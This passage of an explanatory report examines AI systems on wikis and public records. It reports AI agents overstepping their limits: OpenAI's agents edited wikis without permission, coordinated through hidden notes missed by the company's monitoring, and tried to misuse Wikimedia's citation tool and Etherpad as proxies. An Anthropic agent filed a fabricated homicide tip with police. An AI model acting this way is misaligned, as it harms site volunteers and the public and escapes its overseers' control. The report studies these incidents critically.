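It remains unclear who at OpenAI knew about the wiki, and when. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that officials had learned of it weeks before the story appeared and had kept it quiet. The visits from OpenAI's network began about eleven weeks before the story. These timelines could both be right if the employees who looked at the site in June did not tell the company's leaders until later. Four people also told Reuters that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted staff who wanted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team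 had discouraged an investigation. Nolan (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company's statement on X did not say what it had known or when.

On 7 September the European Commission confirmed it had received an incident report about the wiki from OpenAI, but would not say when it arrived. According to Nolan, the EU's AI Act gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a serious incident, and two days for the most serious ones. Constantin doubts that the rules clearly apply. The code of practice OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and a wiki full of agents' messages is not obviously either.

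### What the Wikimedia Foundation found

News of DseWiki and similar cases led the Wikimedia Foundation to investigate its own sites, with a focus on OpenAI's agents. It published its findings on 5 October in a statement by Selena Deckelmann, its chief product and technology officer. The foundation words its findings cautiously, repeatedly saying that it "believes" OpenAI operated the agents.

The Wikimedia Foundation found no edits on pages that general readers see. Apart from the sandbox tests, it found a few changes to the configuration of a citation tool. Such tools typically look up a web page and fill in the details of a reference for an editor, so they can request pages from other sites. The Foundation believes the agents were trying to use the tool as a proxy that would fetch data from other services for them, and it calls these edits "potentially malicious". If this had worked, the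 owners of those services would have seen requests from Wikimedia and might well have complained to the Foundation.

Agents also tried and failed to use Etherpad, a public note-taking tool that the Foundation hosts, as a proxy. Other agents, probably also OpenAI's, used Etherpad to write notes about their tasks. Such notes could grow into a message board like the one on DseWiki, but the Foundation found no evidence that agents had used its systems to coordinate or had compromised its systems or data.

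Most of the activity was reading. The agents made millions of automated requests for data and crawled millions of pages, mainly on Wikidata, a database of facts that Wikipedia draws on, and Wikimedia Commons, a library of images and other media. They also sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which lets people search that database. The Foundation says this traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage of the query service in May.

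The investigation concentrated on one company, so it does not show how many agents from other developers edit Wikimedia's sites. Greig (2026) reports in *Wikimedia Foundation: OpenAI agents tried to edit pages and compromise notes tool* that the Foundation made its findings easier to check by publishing a list of the edits.

OpenAI told reporters that it was reviewing the activity with Wikimedia. Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems* reports that OpenAI had not independently verified that its agents contributed to the outage. The French version of the Foundation's statement, published on 20 October, added no new findings.

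OpenAI's later announcements were about its agents in general. In November, California sued the company over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI then agreed to let four outside organisations examine its models and safeguards. The agreement could help wikis if the examiners catch unwanted behaviour before agents reach the web, but it does not give moderators anyone to contact about behaviour the examiners miss.

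### Press reports that went further than the evidence

Some news reports made these findings sound worse than they were. Infostart's *A Wikipédiát is megfúrták az OpenAI elszabadult ügynökei, belepiszkáltak ebbe-abba* (2026), a Hungarian report, says that OpenAI's agents edited Wikipedia articles, but adds a few lines later that the edits were tests that the public could not see. Greig describes edits to Wikipedia pages "that were not published", which might suggest that something had intercepted them. The wikis did save the edits, but almost all were on practice pages. No reader of an article is known to have seen a false statement because of them.

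Sabah's *Wikipedia'yı çökerten gizem çözüldü* (2026), a Turkish report, also overstates the outage. It says the Foundation had blamed the agents for a major system outage that partly took down Wikipedia on 7 May. The Foundation said only that the agents may have contributed to a partial outage of the Wikidata Query Service. The Foundation's own incident report, to which Greig links, is dated 13 May.

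The Wikimedia Foundation's own French translation of its statement contains a mistake. The introduction says that some attempts to exploit the note-taking tool succeeded, but the English original and the more detailed list further down the French page both say that they were unsuccessful.

Mistakes like these can get back into Wikipedia because its editors rely heavily on news reports as sources. Someone writing about the May outage could cite Sabah in good faith and add a false cause to an article that no agent had edited.

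### What agent traffic costs a wiki

*Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, by Petrillo and Müller of the Wikimedia Foundation, explains that an automated request can put much more load on Wikimedia's servers than a person's. The Foundation runs two main data centres and five caching centres, which keep copies of popular pages close to readers. When a famous person dies and a million people open the same article, the caching centres can answer most of them from a stored copy. A program that requests a million different pages will request many that hardly anyone reads. The caching centres have no copies of these, so the main data centres have to handle the requests, which takes more work.

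This explains why bots account for 35% of page views on Wikimedia's sites but 65% of the most expensive traffic. The Foundation also reported in 2025 that its bandwidth use had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of bots.

These figures show that automated traffic was already straining Wikimedia's systems before the events on DseWiki, and millions of extra requests would have added to that strain. They don't show how much OpenAI's agents cost the Foundation, because they predate those events and cover every kind of bot, including the crawlers that collect text for training AI models. The Foundation has not published a figure for that cost.

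The Foundation pays for its servers largely with donations. It offers heavy users paid access suited to their needs, and has arranged this with several technology companies. OpenAI is not one of them, according to Engadget's *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity*. Even a company willing to use the proper channels might not know how much data it was taking. Petrillo and Müller say that several teams in a large company may collect the same data without the company knowing the full extent of it.

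Reading pages does not damage them, but too many requests can overload a service, which may turn human visitors away and keep staff from other work while they deal with the outage. On DseWiki, the damage came from edits, and repairing it took the moderator's time rather than money. Wikimedia has security staff who could investigate millions of requests, whereas a small wiki may have only one volunteer to investigate and clean up.

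### Edits that were by-products

Von Arx told Reuters that it was "extremely unlikely" that OpenAI wanted its agents to write on the wiki. OpenAI described the incident as misalignment, which supports her view. In both episodes, the edits seem to have been by-products of tasks unrelated to improving or damaging a wiki.

The agents on DseWiki wrote for other agents, unlike spammers, who want people to see an advertisement. A page could help the agents finish the test even if no human could understand it or ever opened it.

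The usual remedies work poorly against edits like these. A moderator can explain the rules to a newcomer, and even TomWikiAssist answered editors on its talk page. But deleting a page from DseWiki removed something the agents were using for their task, and some of them responded by making a copy. Only OpenAI could remove the reason for the edits, by stopping or changing the test.

But OpenAI may have had little reason to look at a wiki, because someone who checks only an agent's answers on a research test will not see where it found them. Copied answers may even make the results look better. The Next Web concludes that OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag thousands of edits to a public site. The visits on 21 June suggest that somebody eventually noticed, but by then the agents had been writing on the wiki for four weeks.

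Neither episode provides evidence that agents put false statements into an encyclopaedia. The Foundation's warning that agents "might" make misleading edits at scale is reasonable, but it is a prediction. The known agents wrote mostly on a dormant wiki and on practice pages. If an agent used a neglected article in the same way, readers could see its notes.

### Why it is hard to say who ran an agent

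Attribution is clearest for DseWiki because OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own. The Wikimedia Foundation's findings are less certain because they are its own conclusions about agents it believes OpenAI ran. The Foundation says it is also concerned about how hard the activity is to investigate and attribute.

A program can use any name when it visits a wiki. Petrillo and Müller note that "anyone can pretend to be 'AIbot'", and that one automated visitor is hard to tell from another. A wiki can therefore block a harmless researcher or search engine by mistake. Network addresses are harder to fake, but if an agent runs on rented computers, its address identifies the company that owns them, not necessarily the one renting them. The agent's developer can compare the time of an edit with its own logs, but the wiki must first guess which developer to ask.

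When volunteers looked for more sites in September, they could read the messages on most of the ones they found but could not tell which company's agents had written them. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, told Axios that he had given the published DseWiki data to his own agent and had it search for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere. He belongs to a group that says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites. Most of the finds are only a handful of posts, and many have not been independently confirmed.

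Searching for familiar phrases may turn up pranks, because anyone could copy the style of the agents' messages once the researchers had published them. Posts reliably dated before 4 September are better evidence, because a prankster could not yet have read the report. Even then, a match shows only that two sets of posts are similar, and agents from different companies might write in similar ways if they had similar tasks.

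One of the sites was a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports that agents made close to 30 edits there between May and July and left links to help each other with their tasks. The researchers think these agents belonged to the same group as those on DseWiki. If the teacher had found the links in June, they could have deleted them in a few minutes, but would have had almost no way of knowing whose agents had left them.

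## WikiVault: an AI translation tool adopted by Korean Wikipedia

WikiVault is an editing tool that uses a language model to translate English Wikipedia articles into Korean and, much less often, to draft new ones. Ted Yoo, a Korean Wikipedian, developed it with support from the Korean Wikimedia association, according to Wikipedia's WikiVault page, and editors have been able to use it since spring 2025. It is not an AI agent, because a person chooses the article, starts the translation and decides whether to publish the result. The published text appears under that person's account.

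TomWikiAssist and OpenAI's agents had no permission to edit, so it is hard to tell how much of the trouble came from that and how much from the ease of producing text. WikiVault helps separate the two because the community runs it, so any strain on reviewers must have a cause other than a lack of consent. The comparison can't show how an agent would behave on Korean Wikipedia, or how bad a model's text would be if nobody checked any of it, although some editors checked very little.

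### A tool from inside the community

*When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (Song, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) traces WikiVault to a shortage of volunteers. One editor interviewed for the paper said Korean Wikipedia had about a tenth as many articles as the English edition, but only about 2.5% as many active contributors. Korean-language sources are relatively scarce, so editors rely on translation to fill gaps. Wikimedia's translation tool, which dates from 2014, worked poorly with templates (reusable blocks such as the information boxes beside articles) and with Korean.

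The developers released WikiVault without first asking the whole community. Korean Wikipedia requires no approval for gadgets, which are optional features that editors switch on in their preferences. One interviewee expected an announcement to start a long argument about AI in general, and preferred to release the tool and withdraw it if people disliked it. Consent came after the release, and at first from a small group. The Wikipedia editor grapesurgeon notes in *WikiProject Korea/WikiVault* that almost everyone in the first public thread was an administrator, and that most of them simply thanked the developers. Even so, WikiVault had an easier start than the Wikimedia Foundation's trial of AI-generated article summaries, which the Foundation paused within days in June 2025 because editors strongly opposed it.

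### Translating, drafting and tagging

An editor finds an English article, selects all or part of its source text and can add instructions for the model. WikiVault tidies the source and looks up the Korean counterparts of its links and templates. The model then translates the text into Korean, using the plain, non-honorific style that an encyclopaedia needs. When grapesurgeon described the tool, the model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. WikiVault automatically cleans up the links and shows the original and the translation side by side, and the editor can change either before publishing. An on-screen notice makes the user responsible for checking the text.

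To draft an article, an editor gives WikiVault a title and a short description. WikiVault then searches Google, writes a short article from what it finds and formats the citations, and the editor can accept or reject each source with a button. Downes (2025) quotes a description of this feature as producing drafts "based on reliable sources". But when an editor at an event on Korean food used it to draft an article on gochujang-jjigae, a chilli-paste stew, it cited blogs and columns that Wikipedia does not accept, so the search for sources had to start again. Drafting accounted for only 0.7% of the articles that editors created with WikiVault from July 2025 on, so almost all the evidence about WikiVault concerns translation.

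WikiVault adds a "wikivault" tag in the page history when an editor publishes through it. Wikimedia Korea asked for the tag so that people could trace these edits. The tag shows patrollers where the text came from, but not whether the editor read it before publishing. Editors can technically bypass the tag, so counts based on it may be a little low.

### What 55 editors produced

Song and colleagues interviewed ten editors who had used WikiVault and analysed Korean Wikipedia's public logs from July 2024 to 23 February 2026. Anyone can check the edit counts against those logs. The interview findings need more caution because the interviews largely left out editors who avoided the tool, and WikiVault's developer co-wrote the study.

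Over the ten months after the launch, 55 people used WikiVault, about 0.1% of everyone who edited in that time. They used it to create 7,607 articles, 11.1% of all new articles, and to add 27.0% of all new content. Content is measured in bytes, which include the code for references and templates as well as prose. Translated English articles often include many references, so WikiVault's share of new prose was probably somewhat lower.

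Nearly 80% of the users had made more than 1,000 edits before they tried the tool. Zhou, Cho and Terveen (2025), in *LLMs in Wikipedia*, interviewed 16 editors who use language models and found that experience made a large difference. Experienced editors knew how to make a model's output follow Wikipedia's rules, while newcomers had to judge the output before they had learned how. The Korean results may therefore be better than a wider group of users would have achieved.

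To estimate the tool's effect, Song and colleagues paired each WikiVault article with a similar one that nobody had edited with WikiVault. They matched existing articles on age, topic, length, readership and recent editing, and followed both from four weeks before the first WikiVault edit to four weeks after it. New articles had no earlier data to compare, so the researchers matched each with another article created in the same week on the same broad topic, and followed both for twelve weeks. They also matched both existing and new articles on whether an English version was available.

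| WikiVault articles compared with their matches | Existing articles | New articles |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 1,767 | 4,360 |
| Length in the first week | 9.1 times | 1.7 times |
| Length at the end | 2.6 times | 1.6 times |
| Page views in the first week | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| Page views at the end | 2.0 times | 0.5 times |
| Chance of an edit in the following week | 8.2 percentage points higher | 1.9 percentage points lower |
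| Chance that an edit removed text in the following week | 5.4 percentage points higher | 2.0 percentage points higher |

New WikiVault articles were 68% longer than their matches at first and still 65% longer after twelve weeks, so editors evidently did not cut them back much. But length is a poor measure of quality, because an article that nobody has checked also keeps its length. The figures for existing articles are harder to interpret, because their advantage in length fell from 9.1 times to 4.4 times within a week. Few of these articles lost any text that week, so deletions probably don't explain the whole drop, and Song and colleagues offer no other explanation.

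Readers seem to have used the expanded articles. The estimate is that views doubled after four weeks, but it is very uncertain, with a range from 6% more views to nearly four times as many. Editors may also have chosen subjects that were about to attract attention anyway. Pages edited with WikiVault received 36.6% of all page views, but this figure includes every visit to a popular article even if the tool supplied only one paragraph.

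In the week they were created, new WikiVault articles were 13.6 percentage points more likely than their matches to lose some text, which suggests that someone was tidying them. It may have been the editor who had just published the article, since the study counts all human edits together. In later weeks, the new articles received about as many edits as their matches, although they were much longer and nearly all were machine-translated.

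### More articles than editors could review

Editors interpreted their duty to check the text very differently. One compared the English original with WikiVault's version and a Google translation before choosing the wording. Another usually published at once and put the article on a personal list to check later. A third saw little need for an extensive check, because the output was hard to distinguish from their own translations. When an editor publishes first and checks later, readers may see text that nobody has read closely, much as they would if an agent had published it.

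Korean Wikipedia already kept a category of translations awaiting review, and volunteers had held events to repair the bad ones. WikiVault users added about 25 new articles a day on average, which is a lot to review because a careful reviewer has to compare each long article with its English original and ideally open the sources too. One interviewee had expected extra work but not on this scale. Another said that 3,366 articles remained in the category, though editors may have translated some of them without WikiVault.

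A backlog grows when edits arrive faster than volunteers can review them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wiki receives 500 edits a day and its volunteers can review 400. The backlog grows by 100 edits a day and reaches 3,000 after 30 days. If the volunteers review the oldest edits first, a new edit then waits seven and a half days, and readers can see it the whole time. Cutting new edits to 400 a day would stop the backlog growing but would not shrink it. To clear it within another 30 days, the wiki would have to cut new edits to 300 a day while the volunteers kept reviewing 400.

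Korean Wikipedia's editors first tried to review more translations by creating a separate category for unreviewed WikiVault translations and forming a team to work through it. The backlog persisted, and one editor began to fear a proposal to ban AI altogether. That editor suggested limiting daily translations and letting administrators restrict users who abused the tool. After a public discussion, the community introduced a daily limit on each user's calls to WikiVault on 23 February 2026. Song and colleagues do not give the number of calls allowed.

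From the start, only registered users could enable the tool, which translated only from English and accepted one request at a time, with a queue to control costs. The developers left it off by default because they worried that people would otherwise create articles quickly and leave others to clean them up. These measures kept the number of users small, but a few dozen experienced editors were enough to overload the reviewers. The study's logs end on the day the daily limit took effect, so it is not known whether the limit solved the problem.

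### English Wikipedia's choices in Korean articles

A translation can be accurate and still unsuitable for Korean Wikipedia. English Wikipedia may accept a sourced description of an athlete as one of the best in the world, but one editor interviewed thought such praise broke the Korean edition's neutrality rule. The same editor replaced Central Asian names that had entered English through Russian with their Uzbek or other local forms. Another thought the English article on Malaysia was well written, but noted that it might not match how Malaysians see their country or what Korean readers need to know.

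Editors had imported such choices since they began translating, but translating by hand required them to think about each sentence. WikiVault let them bring over a whole article without doing so. One interviewee had begun to see more editors treat English Wikipedia's information boxes and article styles as entirely correct. Many also trusted its references without checking them, partly because the books were hard to obtain in Korea. A mistake in the English article could then enter the Korean edition with a citation that made it look reliable.

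Some editors responded by working more on content WikiVault could not supply. They held an event to develop local content, and one travelled to Gongju and Buyeo to gather photographs and material. Another said that an article increasingly needed something found only in Korean Wikipedia to earn the edition's highest quality rating. The logs show no general fall in the production of articles without an English counterpart. This is mildly reassuring, but with so few users it is weak evidence of what would happen if hundreds adopted the tool.

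The evidence that English Wikipedia's influence grew comes from the interviews. Song and colleagues did not compare the Korean articles with their originals to count the choices carried over. They also did not check the articles for accuracy, so nobody knows whether WikiVault's translations contain more errors than translations done by hand.

### Whether the same conditions could hold for an agent

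Song and colleagues conclude that three conditions, which they call legitimacy, limitations and legibility, let the community learn from WikiVault and change course. By legitimacy they mean that the community developed the tool itself, for work its members wanted done. An agent could meet this condition if a wiki's editors built it or approved it in advance. But editors accepted WikiVault on the understanding that whoever published a text was responsible for it. An agent's operator can make the same promise, but it means less if the operator hasn't read the text. Translations can meet resistance even when people are involved. The Open Knowledge Association, whose 80 translators have published 10,000 articles in three years, acknowledges in The Signpost, Wikipedia's community newspaper, that its work has attracted "serious scrutiny".

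WikiVault's limitations would be harder to reproduce for AI agents. WikiVault runs on servers that Wikimedia provides for community tools, so the developers could add a daily limit to the tool or withdraw it. A wiki has no such control over an agent that runs on its operator's own computer. The wiki can limit how often each account may edit, but this works only if the agent keeps to one account. OpenAI's agents spread their posts on DseWiki over thousands of names, so a daily limit on each account would probably have stopped few of those posts. Agents also lack the limits that tiredness and jobs place on WikiVault's users.

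Legibility means that other editors can see where the tool was used. On Korean Wikipedia, the tag let editors find WikiVault's articles, categorise them and cite actual numbers when arguing about the backlog. An agent's edits could also be tagged if it worked through a tool that added tags automatically. If it uses the same editing form as everyone else, editors have to rely on the agent or its operator to disclose its use, and TomWikiAssist did so only after an editor had left a warning.

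## Grokipedia: an encyclopaedia written and edited by an AI model

Grokipedia is an online encyclopaedia that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (since renamed SpaceXAI), launched on 27 October 2025. The company's language model, Grok, writes the articles, accepts or rejects changes that readers suggest, and makes changes of its own. No person has to approve publication, unlike on Korean Wikipedia, where a person has to decide to publish each machine translation.

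All of Grok's edits to Grokipedia are authorised, because the same company owns the site and runs the model. Grokipedia therefore shows what can go wrong with AI editing even when nobody has broken a rule. It has no outside editors who could block the model or revert its edits, as volunteers did with TomWikiAssist.

### How Grok produces an article

Shortly before the launch, Musk said that Grok checks a source such as a Wikipedia page for what is true, partly true, false or missing. It then rewrites the page to remove falsehoods, correct half-truths and add missing context (Fortune, 2025). The company has not published details of the method.

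At first, Grok left much of Wikipedia's text unchanged. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, found that 56% of the articles they collected were basically derived from English Wikipedia. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, found that in the launch version Grok was more likely to rewrite pages with many references and recent disputes among Wikipedia's editors, and more likely to copy the most-read pages unchanged.

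The added context was not always true. PolitiFact found that the article on the Canadian singer Feist was a copy of Wikipedia's with one new line, which said that her father had died in May 2021 but cited an article from 2017.

*LLMpedia* (2026), which describes an encyclopaedia its researchers generated from a language model, also examined Grokipedia in February 2026. One Grokipedia article still contained text from Grok's exchanges with an outside tool, which suggests that Grok looks up material as it writes. Other articles confused people with each other, including a politician with a basketball player. The researchers rated 79.1% of Grokipedia's statements true and 1.8% false, compared with 86.0% and 0.8% for their own encyclopaedia. They had an interest in that comparison, but about a fifth of Grokipedia's statements were rated neither true nor false, which is still a reason for caution.

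### How readers propose changes

A reader with an account can highlight a passage and suggest a change through a form. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) reports that the suggestion is marked "in review", then "approved" or "rejected", and that an approved suggestion is later marked "implemented". Grok makes the decision and writes an explanation. Each article has a public log of suggestions and their outcomes, though in November 2025 PolitiFact found no way to see past edits.

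The log is a poor substitute for Wikipedia's page history, which keeps every version of the text. DiResta and Robertson had to compare copies saved by the Wayback Machine, an independent web archive, to find out whether articles had changed.

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University collected edits from the site's public feed between October 2025 and January 2026. Grok's suggestions surged in December and came to make up more than three-quarters of the total, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). Grok accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people. The median decision took about three minutes.

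Grok sometimes rejects its own suggested edits. It suggested saying in the article on Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic member of Congress, that she had refused an interview with a Fox News host. It then rejected the addition as a minor personal conflict that would distract from more important events. A human editor might well have made the same decision.

DiResta and Robertson later examined 225,496 suggestions on 34,519 pages and attributed 57.8% of the suggestions to Grok's accounts. That share is lower than the Tow Center's figure partly because their data run into the summer, when only people were still submitting suggestions. Before late April, Grok approved 76.5% of the suggestions labelled as factual updates. Neither audit reports how many of the approved changes were correct, so a high approval rate could mean the suggestions were good or that Grok approved bad ones too readily.

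### The freeze in April and the restart in September

DiResta and Robertson began their audit after noticing suggestions that had waited more than six weeks. They submitted a simple one, that SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June, and it joined the queue behind identical suggestions from other readers. At the time, Grokipedia published no list of its most popular pages, so they built one by typing the 10,000 most common words in its page titles into the search box, which suggested the most-viewed matches. On the pages they checked, decisions stopped almost completely after 25 April, and 13,002 suggestions were still waiting in August. They also found archived copies of about 480 pages from both before and after 24 April, and the text had not changed on any of them.

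They doubt that junk had overwhelmed the system, because 97% of suggestions carried the label for factual updates. That is weak evidence, since a false or promotional suggestion can carry the same label. Grok's accounts stopped submitting suggestions, in stages, between March and mid-April, before readers' suggestions got stuck. This is stronger evidence, and it points to a decision or a fault inside the company.

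The audit also found that the log was unreliable. Grok apparently rewrote much of the encyclopaedia on 14 March, which broke the links between old suggestions and the passages they referred to. Many accepted suggestions then appeared in the log as rejected. Of ten suggestions that Grok had approved for the article on the actress Prunella Scales, nine were later listed as rejected, although the article seemed to include them. An approval rate calculated from the later log may therefore be too low.

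Edits resumed in September. Mynet's Turkish report *Grokipedia aylar sonra yeniden harekete geçti* describes a test by the technology site The Verge, in which Grok accepted a video game's release date and put a request for a new article under review. Grok had checked Barack Obama's article two days earlier, but had not checked the Honolulu article's sources for about seven months. ETV Bharat's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia Gets A Newly Refreshed Design* (2026) reports that the company released version 0.3 on 30 September, with a redesigned page of live edits and a list of the latest edits on the homepage.

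Reports from the summer that describe the site as frozen are therefore out of date. The two audits of Grok's decisions cover only the period before the restart, so they do not show how strictly Grok reviews suggestions now.

### Which sources Grokipedia cites

The most detailed study of Grokipedia's sources, *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026), uses articles collected in September 2026. The researchers matched 1,000 of the English Wikipedia articles that people had revised most often with Grokipedia's articles on the same subjects. They collected about 594,000 citations and used a language model, Gemini Flash 3.6, to sort them into eight types of source, including academic work, news and user-generated content (such as posts and personal blogs). The model classified the cited work itself, so a scholarly book counted as academic even if the link led to Google Books.

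To test the sorting, the researchers had a second model classify 400 of the citations, and the two models agreed on 81.8%. Two people then checked 200 of the 400. Where the models had agreed, the people usually agreed with each other too, and the main model matched their shared answer in 134 of 135 cases. Where the models had disagreed, the people agreed on only 15 of 50 citations, and the main model matched their answer on three of those. Errors like these are too small to explain the broad differences between the encyclopaedias, but they may explain small differences between similar types, such as news and opinion.

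| Citations in the matched articles | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Average article length in words | 10,201 | 11,785 |
| Citations per 1,000 words | 34.0 | 21.8 |
| News, as a share of all citations | 43.5% | 30.9% |
| Academic share in history and society | 36% | 14% |
| Academic share in geography | 29% | 12% |
| Academic share in science and technology | 35% | 25% |
| Academic share in culture | 14% | under 5% |

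Overall, academic work made up about 27% of Wikipedia's citations and 10% of Grokipedia's. User-generated content made up a share of citations 4.9 times as high on Grokipedia, and the share of publications by campaign groups and think tanks was 2.7 times as high. The gap varied widely between articles. The two encyclopaedias used nearly the same mix of sources for Switzerland and the iPod, but very different mixes for the Holocaust and the American Revolutionary War.

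Triedman and Mantzarlis had reported almost the opposite for the launch version, finding that Grokipedia relied more on academic sources than Wikipedia did and cited twice as many sources. They classified the websites that each encyclopaedia cited most, whereas Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified individual citations. A count of websites misses scholarly books that Wikipedia cites through Google Books or without any link. Grok had also rewritten much of the site between the two studies, and the later study covers only heavily revised subjects.

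Readers who want to check a claim about history will find a scholar's work behind it less often on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, although a source's type doesn't show whether it is accurate or supports the sentence that cites it. Triedman and Mantzarlis also found 42 citations of Stormfront, a neo-Nazi website, and 34 of InfoWars, which promotes conspiracy theories. These were a tiny share of Grokipedia's citations, but English Wikipedia had none.

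### When the writer is also the reviewer

A reviewer is useful mainly for catching mistakes that the writer would miss. In a hypothetical example, a writer makes 100 false statements and a reviewer with different knowledge catches 80 of them. If the reviewer is instead the same model, consults the same web pages and misreads them in the same way, it may miss nearly all 100. Grok rejects some of its own suggestions, so its review isn't a formality, but this isn't evidence that it catches factual errors, because a model can reject a trivial addition and still approve a false one.

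On 31 January 2026, Grok suggested adding to Musk's article that the files on Jeffrey Epstein, the convicted sex offender, had never mentioned Musk. A batch released the day before mentioned him several times. CJR does not report whether Grok accepted the suggestion, but the site's process did not require a person to review it. Many of Grok's suggestions seem to follow trending topics on X, the social network that Musk also owns, so a popular falsehood there could influence both what Grok suggests and how it reviews the suggestion.

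Readers can suggest corrections to Grokipedia, which brings in some outside knowledge, but they can't discuss a decision with other editors and change it together. On Wikipedia, an editor who loses an argument can set out their case on the talk page and ask others to join in, and anyone who later doubts the article can read the whole dispute. Wikipedia's editors are often wrong, and their arguments can last for months. But *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) cites earlier research that found less bias in Wikipedia articles that people had revised more often, which suggests that editors correct each other.

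It is also hard to find a person who will answer for Grokipedia's decisions. During the freeze, a frequent contributor wrote on X that someone he took to be an xAI employee had acknowledged the problem but could not say when it would end. Thirteen people had submitted 42.6% of all readers' suggestions, nearly 40,000, and xAI gave them no public explanation. xAI is responsible for what it publishes, but a reader who disputes a sentence deals with Grok. Ryan McGrady, a researcher at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told CJR that Grokipedia was "unambiguously one person's encyclopedia project". It is unclear how much Musk influences individual decisions.

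### Musk's case for the design

Musk considers Wikipedia an extension of what he calls legacy media propaganda, and he presents Grokipedia as a less biased alternative. An AI model can also review corrections at any hour and cover subjects that no volunteer has written about.

Grokipedia was very fast while the system was running. A three-minute decision is faster than Wikipedia's review of newcomers' drafts. In January, the video maker Nuseir Yassin found a 10,000-word article about himself that he judged 95% accurate, though it said he was divorced when he had never married. In a post quoted in IBTimes UK's *Can Elon Musk's Grokipedia Beat Wikipedia?*, he welcomed not having to beg an anonymous editor for a correction. People with a false claim in their biography have good reason to want that. But anyone who found such a claim in May had to wait until at least September, because no volunteer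 could correct it while Grok was idle.

Grokipedia has grown from about 885,000 articles to more than six million. DiResta and Robertson consider many of them thorough and well structured, though millions of the less prominent pages have had no visits. The launch version covered few topics that Wikipedia didn't, since nearly every article had the same title as one on Wikipedia.

The claim that Grokipedia is less biased than Wikipedia has the weakest support. Musk's complaint about Wikipedia has some basis. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) cites a small study of six article pairs that found mostly left-leaning framing in both encyclopaedias, with Grokipedia somewhat further right. But moving an article to the right doesn't necessarily make it neutral.

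Koch and Posztos compared the biographies of 1,614 American politicians on Grokipedia and Wikipedia, using a classifier to estimate whether each sentence's author supported conservatives or liberals. In February 2026, 89% of Republicans' biographies read as more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, while Democrats' biographies were almost evenly split. For the 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress, the researchers also compared each biography's lean with how conservative the person's votes were. The more conservative the votes, the more conservative the biography, and this relationship was about twice as steep on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. As a result, the most conservative politicians' biographies were further right on Grokipedia and the most liberal ones' were further left. The pattern was still there in November.

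Some of this may reflect fuller descriptions of a politician's positions, because the classifier cannot distinguish describing a view from endorsing it. One example does look like endorsement. Wikipedia says that Ohio governor Mike DeWine signed a law restricting abortion, while Grokipedia introduces the same fact by calling him "a longstanding pro-life advocate". The study found no extra shift for Republicans in races where Musk's political fund had spent money. Its results count against both the claim that Grokipedia is more neutral and the suspicion that it simply favours Musk's allies.

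### AI systems that cite Grokipedia

Other AI systems already use Grokipedia as a source. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis by Ahrefs, a company that sells search-analysis tools. It found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI systems' answers, mostly in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had roughly 25 million, about 70 times as many. The exact numbers depend on which questions Ahrefs examined, but the comparison gives a fair idea of scale.

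The number of human readers is less certain. The traffic firm Similarweb estimates that the site had 6.7 million visits in June 2026, while Grokipedia's own counter shows more than 83 million views of Obama's article alone since the launch. Automated programs probably account for many of those views.

The sociologist Taha Yasseri warns in Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia and the risks of invented knowledge* that "fluency is easily mistaken for reliability". Errors can spread further when a chatbot answers a question with a sentence from Grokipedia but doesn't show the article's log or the rest of its sources. During the freeze, a chatbot could also repeat an out-of-date article that readers had already tried to correct.

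## Fabricated citations in court records and legal databases

No public report describes an AI agent altering a record in a legal database. False text has instead reached Westlaw and LexisNexis through the courts. A lawyer or a judge's assistant takes an invented case from a chatbot, a judge cites it in an order, and the databases reproduce the order because it accurately records what the court said.

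Agents have sent false information to other public bodies. *Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police* (2026), which relays a BBC report, describes an agent that submitted an invented murder tip to Philadelphia police through a public web form in July 2026. The agent was running an automated test on randomly chosen websites. A spam filter caught the tip before any investigator saw it, but Anthropic took more than two months to discover what the agent had done. Carlson (2026), in *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents*, mentions agents that altered a third party's database but does not say it was a legal database.

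### How an invented case got into Westlaw and Lexis

In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan penalised two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. He named the invented cases in his opinion and attached a copy of one, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, with a do-not-cite watermark.

In UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), a law librarian who was refreshing both databases that night describes what happened next. Westlaw and Lexis, LexisNexis's research service, both added the full text of the fake case along with the opinion. The citations in the fake case became links to other fake cases. Within a few days, the publishers had removed the text, added disclaimers and put the fake case back as a readable image without links.

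The publishers' systems processed the fake case like a real one, even though nobody was trying to deceive the databases and the judge's warning was clear to anyone who read the page.

The repair seems to have worked. By June 2026, Lexis listed 289 later citations of *Mata* by other courts and Westlaw listed 265. Only one other court had cited *Varghese*, and it did so to describe the danger of invented cases.

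### A Georgia divorce case

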